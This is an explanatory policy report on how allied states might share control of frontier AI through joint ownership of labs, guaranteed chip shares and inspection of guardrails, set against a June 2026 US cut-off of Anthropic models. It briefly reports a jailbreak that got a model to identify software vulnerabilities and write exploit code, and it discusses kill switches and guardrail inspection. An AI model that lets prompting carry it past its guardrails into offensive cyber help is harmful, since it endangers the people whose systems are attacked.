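# Sharing control of frontier AI among allies: joint ownership of labs, guaranteed shares of AI chips and inspection of model guardrails

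## What allies are asking for, and why

A handful of companies, most of them American, build the world's most capable general-purpose AI models. A company or project that does this is called a frontier lab, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Proposals to share control of frontier AI among allies would give allied states a more secure position than customers have. They would own part of the labs or vote on how the labs are run, receive a fixed share of the world's AI chips, and have a right to check that models in use have the safety measures their makers promise. Most of these states are middle powers, meaning countries other than the United States and China that have some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands.

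A trained model is in practice a very large file of learned numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model if they also have enough compute, the processing capacity that AI chips supply. Training a new frontier model takes tens of thousands of those chips working together. The leading American labs don't release the weights of their best models, so a ministry in London or a bank in Frankfurt that uses one sends its questions to a data centre and gets answers back. This access depends on the lab's willingness and the US government's permission, which the government withdrew for almost three weeks in June 2026.

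### The June 2026 cut-off

Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model but have different guardrails, the measures that stop a deployed model from giving certain help or taking certain actions. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human specialists. Mythos 5 has fewer guardrails, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for using the model in defensive cybersecurity. Everyone else got Fable 5, to which Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that read conversations live and block the answer when a request looks harmful. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent, so that someone who got slightly past them would still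 be some distance from anything dangerous.

Three days after the launch, Anthropic received an export-control directive. Export controls legally limit what may pass to foreign countries or foreign persons, and until then the familiar examples in AI were limits on chips. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably tell a user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

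The directive cited national security and, by Anthropic's account, gave no details. A report by Amazon researchers had prompted it. They had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its guardrails, and used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's*, which relays Politico and Reuters, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House on 11 June. Officials then spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, and finally gave it a 90-minute deadline. A senior White House official called the export controls "a last resort". Anthropic replied that the finding was minor. It tested other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7,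 and reported that they found the same flaws.

Both accounts come from parties to the dispute, though Anthropic named models that outsiders can test. Who was right hardly matters to the allies, because Britain, Canada and France did nothing to cause the order in either account.

Britain got no exemption, though Keir Starmer's government reportedly spent the following weekend lobbying for one. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026), citing the Telegraph and a source close to President Trump, reports that there was "zero chance" of one. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) also reports a British request and an American refusal. But the "zero chance" quote comes from one unnamed person, and City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* said only that the White House was "poised to reject" the plea. Starmer's spokesman told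 Politico that Britain had made no such request, according to vc.ru's *Премьер-министр Великобритании запросил у США доступ к Claude Mythos и Fable*, a Russian-language summary of the coverage. Perhaps ministers sounded out the White House without making a formal request.

The US government eased its restrictions for American organisations first, letting Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of them on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over which foreign partners could have Mythos 5. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it remained unclear what the company had done to address the government's worry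 about foreign users. The Commerce Department also kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

The June order cut off Americans along with foreigners only because Anthropic could not tell them apart, and within days more than 170 technology executives signed an open letter against it. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers and their customers to consider internal controls for establishing users' nationality. If labs build such checks, a later order can apply to foreigners alone, and Washington will probably hear fewer complaints at home.

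### What governments said

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said on 14 June, on his way to the G7 summit in France, that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be doing something wrong if they accepted the situation and failed to "build out and diversify" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). Emmanuel Macron said France would not buy models that someone could switch off overnight. Narendra Modi asked at the summit for "broad and inclusive" access. The European Commission called security a shared concern and warned against measures that discriminate against partners, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*.

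The Commission had a particular grievance. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it within days (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). At the G7, leaders discussed a scheme to give access to "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, according to a source in The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*.

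In the statements above, these governments asked for access or for alternatives to American models, but not for shares in Anthropic, a vote on its releases or a quota of chips. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, came closest to asking for a say in the decision when he told Axios that trusted partners should be part of the process, so that all of them applied similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed". The fuller demands come mostly from researchers and policy writers, who base them on the observation that the allies have something to bargain with.

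### Who depends on whom

Allies depend on the United States for AI infrastructure. Clemens Fuest, president of the German economic research institute ifo, put the American share of the global total at 75 per cent, China's at 15 per cent and Europe's at less than 5 per cent in a research note that DW reported in June 2026. That leaves a little over 5 per cent for Japan, South Korea, India, the Gulf states and all other countries combined.

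Fuest's figures concern who controls the infrastructure, which can differ from where it is located. Chatham House mentions data centres in the Emirates and Norway among the projects that Washington and OpenAI favour. A host country can tax a data centre, inspect it or, in an extreme case, cut its power. These powers give the host some leverage, but no right to use the models that run there.

The United States, in turn, relies on its allies for much of what goes into making AI chips. An AI chip is a processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), built for training and running large models. Nvidia, in California, designs the best-known ones; AMD, Google and Amazon design others. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes Nvidia's leading chips, mostly in Taiwan, with newer capacity in Arizona. TSMC draws the finest circuits with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which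 project a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines. It buys their mirrors from Zeiss in Germany and builds their light sources in California, which is one reason Washington has influence over where the machines go. Each finished processor also needs stacks of fast memory mounted beside it, which come from the South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung and the American firm Micron. Japanese companies supply much of the light-sensitive coating used in lithography.

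The United States currently relies on Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan to make leading AI chips, and those countries need American cooperation to use the best models. An American cutoff takes effect much faster than an allied one would. Anthropic's models became unavailable within about a day of the directive. If the Netherlands stopped shipping lithography machines, TSMC would keep making chips with the machines it already has, and the chips already in American data centres would keep running for years. An ally's refusal would slow the growth of American compute but not reduce the existing stock. Allies therefore have the most leverage when they negotiate well before a crisis.

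Washington acknowledges that it and its allies need each other to secure supply. In late June, while the June order was still in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, a US-led effort to secure AI supply chains and critical minerals. Another accord followed in November, when the US State Department said that no country could secure the foundations of the AI era alone, according to Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?*. The article lists commitments on theft, illicit transfer and weak points in supply, but none that gives signatories a right to use American models. That same month, the Commerce Department required exporters to obtain a licence before shipping advanced AI chips to Singapore and four other countries, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*.

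### What each demand would protect against

Allies want a say in the labs to protect themselves against being cut off. In the strongest version, several states would take ownership of a lab or hold formal decision rights over it. The proposal for an "Intelsat for AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) is modelled on the satellite consortium that the United States and its partners set up in 1964. A weaker version, which needs no treaty, appears in an essay on middle powers from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very capable AI. The essay suggests that middle powers invest billions or even trillions in the leading AI companies once those companies go public, in return for guarantees of access. The idea was topical because Anthropic had filed for a public listing days before the June order.

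The June events also show the limit of the weaker form of this demand. The order came from the government and bound the company, whose managers wanted the models back on. Amazon was already an investor in Anthropic, and its chief executive influenced what happened by going to the White House. An allied fund with 10 per cent of the shares and a signed promise of access would have had a claim against a company that was legally forbidden to honour it. To protect allies' access, an agreement has to bind the US government as well as the lab, which makes it much harder to win.

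Allies want a guaranteed share of chips to protect against a slower danger, falling behind. An allied share would reserve a fixed fraction of AI chip production for allied states or buyers in them. With its own compute, a country could run models whose weights are public, host a frontier lab's model on its own soil if the lab agreed, or train a model itself. Fuest addresses the same weakness, but he calls for building more data centres, chip factories and energy infrastructure inside the EU, not for reserving a share of someone else's output. Chips alone would not have restored Fable 5 to anyone in June, because a country with chips but no weights can run only the models others have chosen to publish.

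Allies want to inspect guardrails because they fear that someone will use AI against them. Some of the evidence for that fear comes from the US government's dealings with AI labs. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of US citizens or for fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Chatham House reports that on 5 June a national security directive required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. A foreign government that relies on these companies' guardrails for its own safety is therefore relying on limits that the US government is trying to remove.

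One government, that of the United States, already has a version of the inspection right. After the June episode, Anthropic promised designated US partners early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that they could test both before a broad release. It also promised to tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks. Britain has had something similar on a voluntary basis through its AI Security Institute, a state body that tests frontier models. Anthropic says the institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. British users still lost access three days after the launch, so a right to inspect is no substitute for a right of access.

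The voluntary arrangement has since weakened. In September 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until US authorities had reviewed them. Politico reported the request and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a US official's explanation that "they're American companies". The institute did not receive Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, but it did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. It still has some access, then, but that access now seems to depend on Washington as well as on the lab.

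Inspection is also harder to use as a defence against misuse by a state, because one underlying model can be released with two quite different sets of guardrails, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Tests of the public version show whether a stranger can get help with a cyberattack, but they reveal very little about the copy that an intelligence agency runs. Chatham House cites reports that Anthropic engineers help the US National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. An ally that wanted assurance about such uses would have to inspect systems that no government readily shows to foreigners.

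### Who argues for which part

This package combines three demands, most of which come from separate proposals. Forethought's essay touches on more of them than the governments do, but it departs from the package at several points.

The essay forecasts that American companies will probably develop superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, on American soil and under American jurisdiction. Its illustration is a United States that produces 99 per cent of world output. It therefore argues that middle powers should use their one source of leverage, which is that the United States needs them in its competition with China. They should help, but insist in return on access to frontier models on the same commercial terms as American firms, with comparable access for their armed forces. They can also invest in the labs, host secure data centres, adopt AI so widely that cutting them off would cost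 the companies dearly, and keep open a credible option of turning to China.

The essay does not propose a fixed share of chips for allies. In its "chips for frontier access" deal, chips go to the United States and allies get use of the models in return. The essay also advises middle powers against building their own frontier models, because catching up looks very hard. Carney and Macron would presumably resist that advice. The disagreement matters because if Europe or Canada can build models good enough for their needs, they have less reason to bargain for a place inside the American system. Otherwise, diversification mostly means choosing between American and Chinese suppliers.

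To enforce the deal, the essay proposes kill switches that would let the allies disable US data centres if Washington withdrew access. (European lawmakers used the same phrase in June for Washington's power over them.) As a fallback, it proposes building superintelligence that would refuse to help the United States or China crush other states. This is more ambitious than inspecting guardrails, and the essay acknowledges a problem with it. The promise would bind only if the United States could not retrain the system, replace it or bomb the data centre where it runs. Checking that is more like judging who would win a civil war than verifying a technical property. In the nearer term, the essay more modestly calls on middle powers to demand to see the specifications that govern how AI behaves inside the US government, and to argue that military AI should obey international law.

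Economics partly determines how much of this the allies need. The essay describes a hopeful case in which access alone keeps middle powers prosperous. AI creates value only when combined with factories, skilled people, suppliers and brands, most of which are outside the United States, and competition between labs may lower prices until most of the gain goes to their customers. This case depends on both points, and the second fails if one lab pulls far ahead or if the labs move into their customers' businesses.

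The essay, whose author lives in Britain and admits the bias, also considers whether stronger middle powers would be good for anyone else. One argument in favour is that a world with several centres of power does not depend on the health of one political system. Another is that allies could press Washington and Beijing to slow a reckless race. But more independent powers may also mean more wars, fiercer competition to deploy unsafe AI, and more difficulty in containing bioweapons. Spreading chips and access among more states adds to the last two of these dangers unless the guardrails apply there too, which is a reason to make inspection a condition of joint ownership and guaranteed chip shares.

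## Several states owning and steering one AI lab

The closest precedent for a jointly owned AI lab is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first worldwide satellite communications network. The United States dominated this commercial business but still needed some of its allies' votes on important matters.

### Intelsat and Urenco

In the early 1960s the US government could have built Intelsat's satellite network alone. American technology was well ahead, and the European governments that considered a rival system concluded they couldn't build one. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) gives three reasons why the US wanted partners anyway. President Kennedy wanted a quick success against the Soviet Union in space, and a shared network would spread American influence in developing countries. His officials also feared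 that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a private system serving only the rich world.

Congress created a private company, COMSAT, in August 1962 to set up a satellite communications system with other countries. Telephone carriers owned half of it and the general public owned the other half, and the President appointed three of its fifteen directors. Two years later the United States, several European states, Canada, Japan and Australia signed the interim agreements that founded Intelsat. Members put in capital and paid for the service they used. They got satellite links, a return on their capital and free access to all of Intelsat's inventions and technical data. COMSAT managed the system and hired other firms to build the hardware.

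Votes followed usage, which the founders estimated from telephone traffic. They counted long-distance domestic calls as well as international ones, which helped the Americans because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico, and the United States started with 60.1 per cent. New members could take at most 17 per cent of the votes, with all founders giving up ground in proportion. MacAskill and Hadshar put the resulting American floor at 50.5 per cent. (Taking 17 per cent off 60.1 actually gives 49.9, so one of these figures is probably slightly out.)

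Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 points. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 points between them, so at least some Europeans had to agree. If the members were still deadlocked after 60 days on budgets, contracts, launches or satellites, the requirement fell to 8.5 points. Europe could therefore delay a launch for two months, but couldn't stop it if the other three voted with the United States. In practice the members took most decisions unanimously.

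Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969, in time for the broadcast of the moon landing. It kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade. The Soviet rival, Intersputnik, started only in 1971 and stayed small.

The United States had secured its favourable terms by promising to renegotiate them. Permanent agreements took effect in February 1973 and capped the American vote at 40 per cent, however much of the system Americans used. Management passed from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979, and a new assembly gave every country one vote. Members could also set up separate regional systems, which the United States had opposed. Those systems, and later fibre-optic cables, took much of the business, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

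Parts of the Intelsat arrangement would be hard to repeat with AI. Armed forces put their secret traffic on their own satellites, so Intelsat's members could share a civilian network without sharing a military one. AI developers can't separate civilian and military uses so cleanly, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed. The Europeans also accepted poor terms in 1964 because everyone expected the American lead to shrink, and they counted on negotiating better terms later. That strategy may not work with AI. If AI widens the leader's advantage, the allies will have less bargaining power in the second negotiation than in the first.

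Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium for power stations, separates ownership from access to secrets. The three countries founded it under the 1970 Treaty of Almelo. The British and Dutch states each own a third of the company, and two German utilities own the rest. Shares bring profits and influence over the business, but they don't entitle anyone to see the designs of its gas centrifuges, which could also make material for bombs. A person needs a security clearance to see the designs, under classification rules that the governments set together.

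The separation is even stricter at Enrichment Technology Company, which makes the centrifuges. The French nuclear company Areva, now Orano, bought half of the firm in 2006, yet Orano's plant in France receives the machines as sealed units that its operators may not examine. The equivalent in AI would be for states to own part of a lab and use its models without ever holding the weights. Urenco's rules have failed badly once, in the 1970s, when Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, copied centrifuge designs and took them to Pakistan for its nuclear weapons programme.

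### Intelsat for AGI

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill turned the satellite precedent into a plan with a draft treaty. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea as giving other countries real influence over a few decisions while the United States runs the rest. MacAskill says that many of the specifics must be wrong and that he chose to be concrete so that people could criticise them. He defines AGI more strictly than most, as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can.

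The plan has nine founding members. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, make up the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany join them because of their place in the chip supply chain. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, despite its chip factories, to improve the chance that China will join later. Taiwan could still buy in under the name "Chinese Taipei". The EU, China and companies worth more than $1 trillion could also buy in. France isn't a founder, although its president was among those who complained most clearly in June.

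The organisation would hire one or more existing labs to train models that it would own, and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the labs would otherwise attempt. Half of its computing capacity would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries. Members would promise not to train any model with more than 10^27 FLOP (a count of the arithmetic operations in a training run) unless the organisation approved. They would also have to let inspectors verify that they weren't giving the model the ability to automate AI research.

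#### Who could outvote whom

The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent is for all countries "in good standing", meaning those that haven't trained large models without permission or attacked members. The last 23 per cent is for sale in stages. (The draft treaty could be read as giving each founder 15 per cent, but eight times 15 is already 120.)

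Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone with its 52 per cent of the vote. The other states could not outvote it on any decision, even together.

Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes, or 66.7 percent. If every share carries a vote, the nine founders together have 67 percent. If the eight smaller founders split their 15 percent evenly, each has just under 1.9 percent. Without the votes of one smaller founder, the others would have 65.1 percent, and Washington would need the remaining votes from countries that had bought shares or were in good standing.

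Under MacAskill's plan, companies can buy shares but can't vote them. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and those shares weren't counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 per cent of the votes, and wouldn't need anyone else's agreement. The outcome also depends on whether countries in good standing can vote their 10 per cent, which MacAskill doesn't specify.

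| Shares that count as votes | Total | US share | What the US still needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shares | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 points |
| All except the 10 for countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | 8 points |
| All except the 23 for sale, if companies buy them all | 77 | 67.5% | nothing |
| Founders' shares only | 67 | 77.6% | nothing |

If all the other shares vote, the United States reaches two-thirds of the vote alone once companies own 22 of the 23 points. If the countries in good standing have no votes, companies need to own only 12.

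The draft treaty doesn't settle which row applies. It makes vote share proportional to equity and denies votes to companies, but it has no rule for the votes that companies would have had. MacAskill's summary gives the United States "52% of votes", which fits only the first row, so he probably meant every share to count towards the total. On that reading, though, the companies' shares would work as permanent votes against, because they count towards the total but nobody may vote them. The companies hold 23 points, so a major decision would need 66.7 of the 77 points that members could cast, and members with 10.4 points between them could block it.

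The summary includes a separate safeguard that would make most of this harmless. A major decision would need the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine) as well as two-thirds of the votes, so any four founders could block it. The four founders from the chip supply chain could do so together, as could the four Five Eyes countries other than the United States.

But MacAskill left this condition out of the draft treaty, which requires only two-thirds of the votes for a major decision. Amending the treaty counts as a major decision, so with company shares excluded, the United States could rewrite the whole agreement by itself. An ally negotiating from this text should worry much more about restoring the founders' rule than about whether its own share is 1 per cent or 3.

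#### What the votes would be worth

The draft lists nine kinds of major decision:

- which lab gets the contract
- limits on the model spec, the document that sets how the AI should behave
- when to deploy a model
- when to release a model's weights
- whether to hand intellectual property to private companies
- whether to exclude a would-be member
- whether a non-member is in good standing
- amendments to the treaty
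- enforcement of the agreements.

A scaling policy, which sets rules for how development should proceed as models become more capable, would also need two-thirds of the votes. The allies would influence pauses mainly through this policy, because starting a particular training run isn't among the decisions that require a two-thirds vote.

The list covers when to deploy a model, but it doesn't mention withdrawing one or refusing customers from a particular country. Unless members read "deploy" broadly, a cut-off like the one in June 2026 would be an ordinary decision that the Americans could take alone. A broad reading would let the allies block a withdrawal. It still wouldn't guarantee them the supply they asked for in June, because no proposal to deploy can pass without the American votes, so Washington could keep a new model to itself.

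Other benefits would not give recipients a say in decisions. Members would receive profits in proportion to what they invested, and could buy frontier chips. Companies and individuals would get only profits. Countries in good standing would have their 10 per cent, half split equally and half by population. With 180 countries, the equal half would come to less than 0.03 per cent each. These countries could also buy access to the models the organisation chose to offer, and would have a promise that nobody would use its AI to violate their sovereignty.

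A country needs more than 1 per cent of the investment for a seat on the board of governors, so small founders might have less say than they expected. Dividing the 15 points evenly would give every founder a seat, but dividing them in proportion to the size of national economies would leave New Zealand far below the 1 per cent threshold.

The US government would also keep the powers any state has over companies and buildings on its territory, including half of the project's data centres. To guard against an American seizure, MacAskill proposes giving the founders kill switches and dividing the encrypted weights among them. His draft makes the arrangement provisional, as the 1964 arrangement was. The members would have to agree permanent terms within five years of reaching AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

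### Belfield's partnership: a say without a vote

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading Western technology companies. His model is the programme that developed the F-35 fighter, in which one American company leads, allies pay part of the cost, and their contributions determine how much technology they receive and how early they get aircraft. His partnership includes Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia, some EU members and Taiwan, which MacAskill leaves out. He favours a joint project partly because of the cost, as he expected training runs around 2030 to need a data centre drawing about five gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce, and hundreds of billions of dollars in total investment.

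Belfield considers three ways for the members to make joint decisions: consensus, one vote per state, and votes weighted by contributions, as at the International Monetary Fund. He thinks all of them risk either gridlock or the United States being outvoted, and he expects Washington to refuse them. In his version, the US government decides, and the allies and companies hear about its plans and comment on them. They have what the economist Albert Hirschman called "voice" and "exit": they can negotiate terms before they join, object afterwards, and leave if they are unhappy enough.

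A member's leverage from threatening to leave depends on what it can take with it. Belfield would put the project's computing clusters in the United States, guarded by American security agencies, so an ally that left would leave behind the clusters it had helped to buy. It could still withhold future contributions. The Netherlands could seriously threaten the project by withholding its lithography machines, though the effect would be slow. Britain and Canada would mainly withdraw money and researchers, and many of the researchers might stay.

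The host country can also expel a partner, as the United States did in the F-35 programme. In 2019 it removed Turkey, which had helped pay for the programme and made parts for the aircraft, because Turkey had bought Russian air-defence missiles.

The allies would still gain use of the models on terms settled in advance, which they lack now. Belfield describes two ways to provide it. The project could run the model centrally and let users in member countries send it requests, as commercial labs do today. Or it could transfer the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each country, under inspection, much as an enrichment plant ships uranium fuel to power stations. A licensed copy in Britain would keep working after an order like the one in June, at least until it became obsolete or the US government found a way to disable it. In such a crisis, that would help Britain more than a small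 block of votes. But Belfield would allow the transfer only with very good security, and under his rules the US government would decide whether it was good enough.

To support the partnership, he ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resistance to misuse. It comes second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgements, which he offers as a contribution to debate. Several depend on allies having enough influence to restrain the United States, which is hard to reconcile with their having no votes. He answers that the US government would have to keep most members broadly satisfied or they would withdraw, so those rankings depend on the threat of withdrawal being credible.

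### Open Global Investment: shares without a treaty

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes keeping the labs as companies and encouraging foreigners to buy shares in them. He notes that this roughly happens already, since anyone can buy shares in Alphabet or Nvidia, but he would take it further. The labs would list their shares publicly, and foreign governments and citizens could buy them, with a cap of perhaps 20 per cent per country. The host government would commit not to nationalise the companies, single them out for punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell. The scheme can have one lab or several, and Bostrom takes no side on which is better.

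Shareholders vote, but some may have little influence. Bostrom's example has three classes of share, with one vote, ten votes and 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the first class, citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI could also buy the others, and founders might receive the most powerful shares. He stresses that the numbers are only illustrative, but under such a system an investor's share of the profits could far exceed its share of the votes. If founders held 1 per cent of the shares, all in the top class, and everybody else held one-vote shares, the founders would cast 91 per cent of the votes. A foreign government with 20 per cent of the company would cast under 2 per cent of the votes but collect 20 per cent of the dividends.

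Foreign states would also have other ways to influence the lab, most of which they already have. They can regulate AI products at home and lobby Washington. Bostrom suggests that if the lab is a public benefit corporation (a company whose charter includes a social purpose), they could sue it in American courts for neglecting that purpose. As a last resort, they could seize data centres on their territory.

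Bostrom's main argument for private ownership is that American law protects property better than it protects treaty commitments. The case against relying on treaties is strong. If Congress passes a law that contradicts an earlier treaty, American courts follow the newer law. Bostrom cites two broken agreements. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing that full cooperation on atomic energy would continue after the war until both sides chose to end it, but Congress ended it with the McMahon Act of 1946, and Britain had to develop its own bomb at great expense. The Treaty of Fort Laramie guaranteed the Black Hills to the Sioux in 1868, but the US Army took the land within a decade, after prospectors found gold. By contrast, the Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking property without due process and fair compensation, and foreign shareholders can claim that protection too. Bostrom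 admits exceptions, including asset freezes under emergency powers.

However, the amendment secures only money. The Supreme Court awarded the Sioux about $100 million in 1980, and they have refused it ever since because they want the land. An ally whose hospitals and banks had lost access to a model would similarly want the access back rather than money. In most cases it couldn't even claim compensation, because the government would have taken nothing from it as a shareholder.

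Under Bostrom's Open Global Investment scheme, the host government keeps its power to block products, impose security rules and restrict sales abroad, and he expects that it might use that power. The June directive was an order of this kind. It would have been legal under even the fullest version of the scheme and would not have broken any of the government's promises.

The scheme does better on sharing the gains. Bostrom compares it with a nationalised American project using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone owns the same, to 1, when one person owns everything. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership and 0.96 for a project that only Americans owned, in equal parts. So even very unequal stock markets spread ownership more widely than a project belonging to one country. But a purely national project is the worst alternative for foreigners, and the calculation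 doesn't show whether they would do better with Bostrom's shares or MacAskill's. Bostrom concedes one disadvantage of shares, that the host country would tax the company's profits first. A treaty could exempt the members from this tax.

### Slow decisions

MacAskill lists bureaucracy as the main disadvantage of an international project compared with an American one. It might make the project slow enough to fall behind competitors, or incompetent enough to lose control of what it built. Bostrom goes further and compares a fast period of AI progress to a military campaign, which commanders have to run by judgement rather than by drafting rules. He noted in 2025 that no international body was running a frontier AI project, and as far as anyone knew no government was either.

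Both joint-project proposals meet this objection by giving foreigners less to decide. Belfield's gives them nothing to decide, while MacAskill's leaves Americans in charge of the day-to-day work. Intelsat's record suggests MacAskill's approach can work, since Intelsat's members agreed on most things and had a global system in five years.

The decisions MacAskill reserves for the allies may be among the most frequent. Intelsat had to choose a new type of satellite only every few years, whereas Anthropic went from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 between June and September 2026, and under his draft each such release would require a two-thirds vote. The draft also lacks a rule for breaking a deadlock, which Intelsat had. Intelsat's rule took 60 days, a long time in this industry, but one that let the United States proceed after a week would largely remove the allies' veto. A better solution might be for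 the members to vote once a year on a standard for safe deployment, and then let the project release any model that met it. The draft's scaling policy could serve as that standard.

Intelsat's founders needed only two years to set up the organisation, which MacAskill and Hadshar attribute to a small group, an interim deal and American impatience. It also helped that the Europeans had no alternative. They acknowledge that the United States depends on its allies much more for AI than it did for satellites, and that countries with leverage may hold out for better terms. The leverage that would earn the allies a meaningful vote could therefore also delay the agreement until it was too late to matter.

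### Leaks

Every additional country with access to a lab adds people whom a spy could recruit. Belfield cites Klaus Fuchs, the German-born British physicist who passed secrets of the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union, though he points out that several of the other atomic spies were American. Intelsat offers no model for limiting this risk because it shared all its technical information with its members, which no one proposes to do with the weights of an advanced model.

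A jointly owned lab compares better with today's labs on security. When Belfield wrote in 2024, no AI company met the third of RAND's five security levels, at which a lab could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. The fourth and fifth levels are for attacks by capable states. Belfield doubts that companies will reach them without a government to compel and help them, because the measures are so unpleasant. They include windowless rooms, a ban on personal phones, and investigation of employees' finances and foreign relatives. A single official project could impose all of these in one place. MacAskill also argues that model weights are easier to protect when only one organisation has them.

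The proposals differ on where to put the computing clusters. Belfield keeps them in the United States, where they are easiest to guard. MacAskill puts half of them in the other founding countries so that the US government can't simply take over the project once it has succeeded, and Bostrom favours spreading data centres across countries for the same reason. Each extra site makes it harder for the United States to seize the project, but also makes theft somewhat easier. Most readers in London or Tokyo would probably accept this trade-off, though an American security official probably wouldn't.

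MacAskill and Hadshar suggest a compromise in which a few founders have full access to the technology and the other members have less. Urenco has worked in roughly this way for half a century, although Khan's copying of a centrifuge design showed that one breach is enough to leak the technology. A model's weights are in some ways easier to protect than a design. Engineers have to see drawings of a centrifuge to build it, but people can use a model, test it and even help run a data centre without being able to copy the weights.

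### Too much power in one place

If a joint project succeeded, no other developer would match it, which is both its purpose and the most serious objection to it. MacAskill wants a monopoly, at least temporarily, because a developer with no close competitor can pause for several months to check whether its systems are safe. But his main doubts include the concentration of power and the loss of innovation when many labs become one.

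MacAskill answers that a coalition of democracies is unlikely to turn into a tyranny, because each member would fear domination by the others and insist on safeguards. He also argues that few democratic leaders want to be dictators, and that the median leader in a group is much less likely to want it than one picked at random. This second argument works only if the median leader has some power. Under his plan, the American president, whoever holds the office, decides ordinary matters. The argument does apply to major decisions if six of the nine founders must agree, which is another reason to put the founders' rule back into the treaty. Those decisions include the content of the model spec, which MacAskill would use to forbid an AI loyal to any single country or person.

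Belfield replies that the power is already concentrated. In 2024 only four or five technology giants and their partners could afford to work at the frontier, so a joint project would reduce perhaps four projects to one. That is still a large step, because it would end the competition between them for customers and employees. He adds that democratic governments would have to debate such an expensive programme in public, whereas the Manhattan Project was secret even from the Vice President. A leader who planned to misuse the technology would find it harder to hide a training run from a dozen partners. This benefit requires only that allied staff be present and informed, not that allies have votes, and it may be the best argument for a partnership as weak as the one he proposes.

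Bostrom prefers to divide power between a company and a government. The lab can refuse to build something dangerous and the state can forbid it, so a plan needs the consent of both. Commenters on his paper objected that insiders often run companies for their own benefit, and that the builders of a very capable AI could make it serve them. He answered that officials and university heads abuse their positions too, and that the choice depends on which people one trusts. That is reasonable, but the company and the government are both likely to be American, and people in other countries may worry that the two will agree with each other.

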